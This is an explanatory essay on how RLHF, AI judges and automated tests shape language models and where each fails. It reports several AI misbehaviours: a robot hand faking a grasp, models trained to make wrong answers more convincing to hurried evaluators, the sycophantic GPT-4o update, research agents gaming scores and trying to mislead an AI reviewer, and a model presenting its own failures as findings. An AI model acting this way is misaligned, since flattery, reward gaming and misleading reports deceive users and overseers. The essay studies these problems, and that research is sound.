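Speech researchers can record a clean original to compare their output with. A chatbot's advice on how to word an apology to a neighbour has no original to compare it with, and nobody has a formula for a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore show people several answers, ask which they prefer, and train the model to write answers that people would choose. RLHF made language models much more useful, but it rewards answers that look good to the person judging them, which can include wrong ones.

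### A backflip and a robot hand

The method first worked on simulated robots and video games. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), written with researchers from DeepMind, describes teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, which people can recognise much more easily than they can define. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. About 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour, were enough. The researchers then spent two hours writing a formula for a backflip, but the robot trained on it flipped less elegantly.

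The same announcement describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators rewarded hovering because it looked like grasping from the camera's position, so the hand could learn it without any intention to deceive.

The evaluators were wrong about whether a hand was holding an object, which is a question of fact. The researchers kept the human evaluators but added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

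### From comparisons to a trained model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps.

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.
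2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a single number, its reward.
3. The language model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

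The second step relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two rewards into a prediction about people. If answer A has reward a and answer B has reward b, then

chance that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose A's reward is 1.5 and B's is 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that people prefer A 73% of the time. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the answer the person chose. That is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. If 73 out of 100 people choose A, the average loss is lowest when the gap is very close to 1. The reward model therefore learns how strongly people favour one answer, but the comparisons don't record why.

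In the third step, the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which was the one that had learned to imitate the contractors:

score = reward − β × log(new probability of the answer / starting probability)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards unusual answers that the reward model overrates, a problem known as over-optimisation.

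Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this setup to work out when training makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users even when they are wrong. If training finds the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. If 73% of people prefer the reply that agrees, its reward is higher by 1. With the penalty β at 0.5, agreement gets a weight of 0.2 × e², or 1.48, and correction keeps its weight of 0.8. The trained model then agrees about 65% of the time (1.48 / 2.28). With β at 1, it agrees about 40% of the time.

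The same process can make a model more honest. If 73% of people preferred the correction, agreement would fall from 20% to about 3% with β at 0.5. The result also depends on the starting model. If it agreed with the false belief only 0.1% of the time, a preference for agreement would raise this to just 0.7%.

### What human feedback achieved

Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the text provided, 21% of InstructGPT's answers included made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

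Automatic scoring would have been a poor substitute for human judgment. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on two large collections of standard language tasks, many of them easy for a program to mark. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78% and 79% of the time. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customer requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

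The contractors' approval was still an imperfect stand-in for what the researchers wanted. During training, the researchers told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluation, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. They hadn't written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the users wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the method fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

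### More approval without more right answers

The robot hand fooled people who couldn't see depth. People who have only a few minutes to judge a long answer may also miss errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would make a model's wrong answers more convincing to people with limited time.

One task used questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. The correct answers came from several people who had read the passages without a time limit. The researchers ran this experiment with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors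 compare two chatbots' answers.

The other task was programming. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. The true standard was a set of tests, 34 on average. For training, the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward in this experiment was a formula that imitated how people check code, so no person's approval entered the training directly.

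Training hardly changed how often the models were right in any of the three experiments, but it did change the evaluators' verdicts:

| Experiment | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
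| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only the items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which items the model could solve don't affect it.

The evaluators weren't careless, since they earned more for correct verdicts and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540). But the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but had a mistake that was easy to spot.

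The trained question-answering models also gave more consistent arguments and invented more plausible evidence. When the reward was true correctness instead, the models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

### Problems in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found what they consider major bugs. In the question-answering experiments, the code cut each passage to its first 482 tokens before giving it to the language model. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified about 88% of those used in training as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, with none of the passage.

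A model trained this way can seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model being trained can still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then corrected the experiment that used general preferences. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could read longer texts, and had it give its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

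They also tried the new model and instructions with the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it wasn't enough by itself to produce that pattern. The older model or the older instructions must have contributed.

The correction is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. In the programming experiment, which they didn't rerun, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. They would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

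Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed rewards were deliberate, because people in a hurry can't check a long passage either, and that cutting off text is common in training software. Their paper mentioned neither choice. The comparison with hurried people is also weak, since the evaluators in the study had the passage, though only for three minutes.

The human results still apply to the models that Wen and colleagues trained, whose wrong answers did become more convincing. But in the question-answering experiments, neither the model nor the reward had access to the truth, so they are weak evidence about ordinary training, where a model can often earn approval by being right. The programming result is better evidence that people miss errors when a model has trained on checks like their own, though nobody has shown how large the effect would be without the faults.

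Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained, tested, released and withdrew the update.

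OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, including whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This change and others had each looked beneficial, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

Adding a useful signal can cause a flattering reply to outscore an honest one, because the new signal reduces the main signal's share of the total score. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and approval for 20%, the honest reply wins by 0.80 to 0.58. If the two count equally, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65.

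Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though their concerns were more about tone and style than sycophancy. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy.

OpenAI chose the test results over the testers' unease and released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

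Two kinds of human judgment conflicted here. A user who presses thumbs-up is quickly judging one reply, usually about their own problem. The expert testers spent a long time with the model and compared its behaviour with OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy. The users' ratings may have accurately reflected what they liked, but it was a mistake to treat them as good evidence of whether the replies were good for the users.

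The testers' unease was a reason to investigate before releasing the update, because they were looking for problems that the other tests didn't measure. It wasn't obviously decisive at the time, since it was vague and a company that cancelled every release that felt slightly off would cancel some good ones. OpenAI has since called the release "the wrong call" and said it would block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence is qualitative or A/B tests look good.

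OpenAI says that user feedback "likely" amplified the problem, but it changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and published no experiment that separates their effects. In an earlier notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that people come to regret, but someone can stay satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

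### Do people prefer to be told they're right?

Later research suggests that flattery can still appeal to people while it affects their judgment. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case they chose. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

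In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. On a seven-point scale, those who got the affirming version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to try to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's replies higher and were more inclined to use it again.

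The researchers couldn't know who was at fault in these conflicts, so some people may have been right to feel vindicated. But results were similar in two further experiments, where people imagined themselves in the place of someone the forum had found at fault. None of the three experiments included a neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving version making people doubt themselves. Either way, people rated the affirming version higher, so a developer who trained on their ratings would get a more affirming chatbot.

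The comparisons that developers collect for training contain a weaker preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly answers in three public datasets agreed with the user. In one dataset, where paid workers chose the more helpful of two answers, the chosen answer agreed more than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values. Much of this preference was appropriate because the user was right.

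When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable answer on Chatbot Arena, but 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. The datasets differed in their people, prompts and instructions, so it isn't clear which of these mattered. Still, human feedback doesn't always favour flattery, and developers may be able to reduce that preference by changing whom they ask and how.

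A weak preference can still matter after training. Excluding ties, the paid workers preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.35. In the earlier example, with β at 0.5, that gap would raise agreement with a false belief from 20% to 34%. This assumes the preference is just as strong when the user is wrong, but it was probably weaker in that dataset for at least some kinds of claim.

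Shapira and colleagues tested reward models on factual questions with added pressure from the user, such as a wrong answer the user believed or a challenge to the language model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that accepted the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

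They then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. On most questions, choosing from more replies made the winning reply more likely to correct the mistake, but where the reward favoured agreement, it made the winning reply more likely to agree with the mistake.

One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false claim. In an example where 73% of people preferred agreement, a penalty of 1 would cancel agreement's advantage in reward and leave the model agreeing 20% of the time, as it did before training. But this requires a program that can recognise when a claim is false and when a reply endorses it. If that program makes mistakes, the model may learn to exploit them too.

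### Sycophancy without approval

Models can become sycophantic even when they aren't trained for approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies.

The warm models' error rate was higher than the originals' by an average of 7.4 percentage points across four sets of questions. The difference grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for the smallest model on one test. Three of the models, when trained to be cold and direct instead, made about as many mistakes as the originals or fewer. In human conversation, warmth often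 goes with avoiding disagreement, and the models may have learned the two together.

Information about the user can have a similar effect without any further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote prompts that invited 14 models to agree with something they should have challenged. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the prompt raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus, so a model can have a user's profile and still disagree with them about as often as it would without one.

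## Can an AI judge stand in for human judgment?

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used one to measure flattery in three large collections of chatbot answers. Developers also train new models on AI judges' verdicts. Using an AI judge costs much less than hiring people, but it is only useful if its verdicts track whatever the people were supposed to be judging.

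### From written principles to a reward

The approach goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. The researchers wrote a short list of principles about avoiding harm. A model used these to criticise and rewrite its own answers, then learned to imitate the rewritten versions. Next, a model picked the answer from each pair that better fitted a principle. To train the reward model, the researchers used these picks in place of human comparisons about harmfulness, but they still used human comparisons about helpfulness. The rest of the training worked as it does with human preferences.

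Developers can also give the judge a rubric, a list of specific things to look for. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes training on such lists. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a sore knee. The rubric might give 3 points for explaining when to see a doctor, 2 for asking about recent injuries and 1 for avoiding jargon. If the judge finds that an answer does only the first and third, the reward is 4 out of 6, or 0.67.

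Other rubrics describe a scale, such as the one Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used for jailbreaks in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Jailbreaks are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. A clear refusal scores 1, a refusal that still gives some help 2 to 4, meaningful partial help 5 to 7, and concrete help 8 to 10.

People still write the principles and choose the points. The judge only decides how they apply to each answer, but that can take a lot of judgment, for example in telling a 4 from a 5 on the jailbreak scale.

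### What kind of instrument is it?

An AI judge resembles an instrument in that it doesn't get tired and, with fixed settings, usually gives much the same verdict on the same text. But a thermometer's reading doesn't depend on what people believe about heat, while a language model has learned from human writing and usually from human ratings. Its verdict is either a prediction of what people would say or its own reading of the text.

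The right standard for checking an AI judge depends on the question. If a developer wants to know which answer users would like, the judge is making a prediction, and the developer should check it against users. If the question is whether a summary contains a claim that isn't in the original article, the developer should check the judge against the article rather than against hurried readers, who might also miss the claim. If the question is whether a reply breaks a company's policy, the developer should check the judge against how the people responsible for the policy would apply it.

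A rubric can make these questions hard to tell apart. In the experiment with the invented dress code, people who only described features produced harsher verdicts than people who applied the rule. An AI judge that checks features one at a time, without being told what the rule is for, may also produce harsher verdicts.

The wording of the instructions also affects the result. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether language models can tell sound research proposals from weak ones, using experts' opinions as one of its reference standards. With standard instructions, an older open model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, caught 5.4% of the weak proposals and passed all of the sound ones. With more aggressive instructions, it caught 55.6% of the weak proposals but passed only 74.4% of the sound ones. Changing the instructions in effect changes the instrument, so developers who do this should check it again.

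Developers also cannot ask several AI judges and trust the majority. Pouillet's figure for the freezing point of mercury was convincing because thermometers with different weaknesses agreed on it. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI judges on proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. It used experts' preferences as the reference standard because much of this research concerns future systems, so nobody can yet check which proposal would help more.

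Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field took part. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

At first, when one researcher preferred a proposal, other experts shared the preference 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards, but agreement was 68% for judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. So Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. After they limited how often any proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained. They estimate that other experts agree with the chosen answers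 on 77% of these. On the 50 pairs where another expert had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts 60% of the time, but only when it reasoned at length. At its lowest effort setting, it matched them 48% of the time. No other model did clearly better than chance. The test is too small to rank the models reliably, since 92 coin tosses would usually come up heads between 40% and 60% of the time, but it does show that none of the models came close to the experts.

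Models that do well on other tests can still do poorly on TASTE. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues describe both as among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks.

### Position, length and other biases

Some of the models' errors had nothing to do with the research. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the probability a model gave each one changed by up to 25 percentage points. Suppose a model gives proposal A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 45% when it comes second. Averaging the two gives 57.5%, which cancels the advantage of coming first. Baig and colleagues did this for every pair, but averaging doesn't make a model better at judging the proposals, and the models most sensitive to order still tended to score worst.

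The models also gave too much weight to the question that had prompted a proposal. Under the rubric, neither the models nor the experts were supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered it. Yet 42% of the models' explanations were based on the question when both proposals came from the same one, compared with 5% when they came from different ones. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points on the 18 same-question pairs.

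This bias may account for much of Fable 5's low score. It matched the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same settings, it matched them on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs, which is much worse than guessing. A judge that scores below chance may therefore be consistently following the wrong criterion.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that AI judges often favoured the answer in a particular position. Two of the three judges tested also usually preferred an answer padded with reworded copies of its own points. The study found hints that some judges favoured their own answers, but had too little data to be sure. Those judges are now obsolete, so the size of the biases will have changed. TASTE can't show whether newer judges prefer their own writing to other models',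 because Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals.

In the same 2023 paper, the strongest AI judge agreed with people on everyday chatbot questions more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. AI judges seem to do much better on ordinary answers than on research proposals, which even experts struggle to judge.

### What agreement with experts proves

When experts are unreliable, an AI judge that agrees with them isn't necessarily accurate. If the experts' labels are right 80% of the time, a judge that is always right would match only 80% of them, while one that had learned to copy the experts' mistakes could match them all. A developer who chose the judge with the higher agreement would then choose the less accurate one.

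This is a weak defense of a score of 60%. A judge with better judgment than the experts could score that low only if the experts often made the same mistakes as one another. That is possible, but nothing in the study suggests it.

A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* worked out that the experts had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The commenter made a similar complaint about the models, which used little text to reason and apparently couldn't search the web.

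Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the disagreements in the experts' recorded discussions by cause. In 17% of cases one expert had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. More time or clearer writing could fix most of these. In another 23%, the experts made different predictions, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations. Doing the research could settle some of those disputes. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and no experiment would show who was right because those weightings are partly a matter of values.

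The right standard for an AI judge depends on what it is judging. Predictions about experiments are better checked against the results than against anyone's opinion. Baig and colleagues note that other researchers have measured research taste this way. A model could do well on such a test and badly on TASTE, so a low score on TASTE doesn't prove that models have poor research judgment in general.

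### AI researchers with a score to aim at

Chen and colleagues gave AI agents a task that let the agents see how well their ideas worked. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, got the model's scores on several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and repeated this for up to 48 hours.

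The score was the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved, so a model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, scores 50%. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. With two benchmarks, scores of 50% and 8% combine to √(0.5 × 0.08), or 20%, and no progress on one benchmark makes the combined score zero, whatever the result on the other.

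The best methods closed part of the gap for every problem, ranging from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted ideas for seven of the problems, after up to eight hours of work on each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports results for deception of 85% for the AI researchers and 20% for the human ones, which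 appears to compare the agents' best methods with the average human idea. The best human idea that passed the tests of general ability closed 51% of the gap, compared with 82% for the best AI method.

Claude Opus 4.8 had done no better than chance on TASTE. Agents built on it could still beat experts' ideas here because they could try many ideas and keep the one that scored best, so they didn't need to know in advance which was good. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, an earlier study with a clear score, reports that agents closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct labels.

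The scores in the newer study still depended on judgment. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* stated in its first version that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The researchers were right to drop the word "objective" from the revised version, because AI judges graded the free-form answers in some benchmarks, and another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both conducted and graded the longer test conversations. Human judgment came earlier, when people chose the benchmarks and inspected about 25 examples and 25 answers from each.

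The revised version also claims only that the methods "largely" preserved the models' general ability. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 to raise the scores an AI judge gave it in test conversations. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full training. The researchers rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested or more likely to refuse harmless requests. Even so, a model that had learned which responses the judge scored highly could get the same score as one that had become safer.

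### Where AI judges help

The best argument for AI judges is how much they can read. Chen and colleagues used one to look for cheating in the full records of 1,601 attempts, which people could hardly have read in detail. It confirmed 39 cases. In most of them, an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping to get a higher score by luck, but in eight, an agent had tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its plans. The true number may be higher, since an attempt that fooled the judge wouldn't be counted.

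AI judges can also find errors that people overlook. OpenAI reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but the models also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the models caught about as many bugs as the models alone, with fewer false reports. Such a model could have helped the evaluators who approved faulty programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, because it only has to point out a possible bug, which a person can then check.

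AI judges are much less trustworthy as the only training target, because the model being trained will find whatever they overrate. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this has happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. He describes the model as "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which might not be what the user wanted. This is an impression from using the model and doesn't show what caused the behaviour. But the behaviour is what one would expect given the example of the PESQetarian, which learned to satisfy a metric that was also meant to predict human opinion.

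Mistakes matter more when AI agents do safety research and other models judge it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this could lead researchers to believe a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Such mistakes would be harder to notice if the judges shared the agents' blind spots.

The evidence supports using AI judges to search large amounts of text for specific faults, and to grade answers against a rubric when someone can check the verdict in the text itself. Developers should have people check a random sample of the answers the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 answers. People check 200 of those and find that 150 are faulty, which suggests that about 375 of the 500 are. They also check 200 of the 9,500 it passed and find 4 faulty ones, which suggests that it missed about 190. By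 these estimates, the judge catches roughly two thirds of the faulty answers. Checking only the flagged answers would hide the misses, which is the same verification bias that affects studies of scans and biopsies.

The models tested so far are not a substitute for experts in choosing which safety research to pursue. They could still suggest proposals, point out earlier work that a reviewer missed, or run cheap experiments to see which ideas work.

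## Do tests, timings and proofs settle whether work is good?

A program can check some work without relying on anyone's opinion, by running code, comparing a final answer with the known one, or verifying each step of a formal proof. Developers now train language models on these results as well as on people's approval and AI judges' verdicts. A persuasive explanation doesn't help a wrong answer pass a program's checks, but those checks cover only part of what people want from the work.

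### Training on checkable results

The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In a common version, an attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and training weights each attempt by how far its score is from the average. Suppose 2 of 8 attempts pass, so the average is 0.25. Each passing attempt gets a weight of 0.75, which makes it more likely, and each failing attempt gets a weight of -0.25, which makes it less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

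When answers are checked against a known correct one, a model that answers 41 instead of 42 earns no reward, however confident its reasoning sounds. But the question-answering models that Wen and colleagues trained for approval could earn a reward by arguing convincingly for a wrong answer.

But the reward is only as good as the check. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and two tests check that the list 1, 2, 3 gives 3 and the list 4, 9 gives 9. A function that returns the last number passes both, though it would fail a test on the list 9, 4. No test of this kind would show whether another programmer can understand the function, which matters if someone has to change it later.

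METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has compared tests with human review twice. In the smaller study, METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects. About 38% of its attempts passed tests written by the projects' own programmers. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts, including 4 that had passed, and found none of them ready to use. They estimated that the four that had passed would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

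### What project maintainers rejected

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which the reviewers were people who run open-source projects. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from such projects. A model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch passes if the changed program passes tests that came with the original human solution.

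Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of these tasks across three projects. Apart from a small side check, the maintainers saw only patches that had passed the tests. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch, and asked them to decide as they normally would, but not to object if a patch lacked new tests.

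Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged into their official code. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. Many of the rest were close, since the maintainers rated the human patches, on average, as 90% of the way to being acceptable. METR treated 68% as the benchmark for a good patch and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore get an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

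After the adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than their scores from the tests, compared with 34.9 points lower without it. These figures imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23% of all attempts, or 33% after the adjustment. On the adjusted figure, maintainers would reject a little over 40% of the patches that passed the tests, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

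Dividing by 68% assumes that the maintainers were equally inconsistent in judging human and AI patches. If the projects' standards have risen since they merged the human patches, some rejections of those patches weren't noise, and the unadjusted gap is closer to the truth. If the maintainers recognised some human patches from their project's history, 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large. The gap doesn't come only from fussiness about final details, because METR found much the same result when it counted every patch that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

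The maintainers also gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't solve the problem or had bugs, and some broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were badly written, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

Whether a patch fixes a bug is a question of fact. If a patch passes the tests but a maintainer finds that it doesn't fix the bug, the tests were wrong, though the maintainers could be mistaken too, since they couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks. Whether code is too long-winded depends on a norm that the maintainers have the authority to set, and the tests don't measure it. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the tests, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, and far more of its failures were only about code quality.

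Tests can also fail good work. METR had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only 1 of the 27 tasks, or 3.7%. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%, and METR hadn't chosen the tasks at random. Human reviewers had also screened the benchmark to remove tests that would reject valid solutions, so unscreened tests may reject good work more often.

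METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The study covered one benchmark and one way of running the models. The models date from mid-2024 to September 2025, so the 24-point gap is a poor guide to how maintainers would treat patches from current models. METR found only weak evidence about whether the gap was growing.

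Newer models still fall short on some work when people judge it by their usual standards. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The tasks were the harder ones, because Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a rerun in which the newer models didn't meet the staff standard either.

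### Developers who felt faster than they were

Human judgment did worse at estimating how long work takes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI tools for each one. They completed 246 tasks.

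Beforehand, they predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

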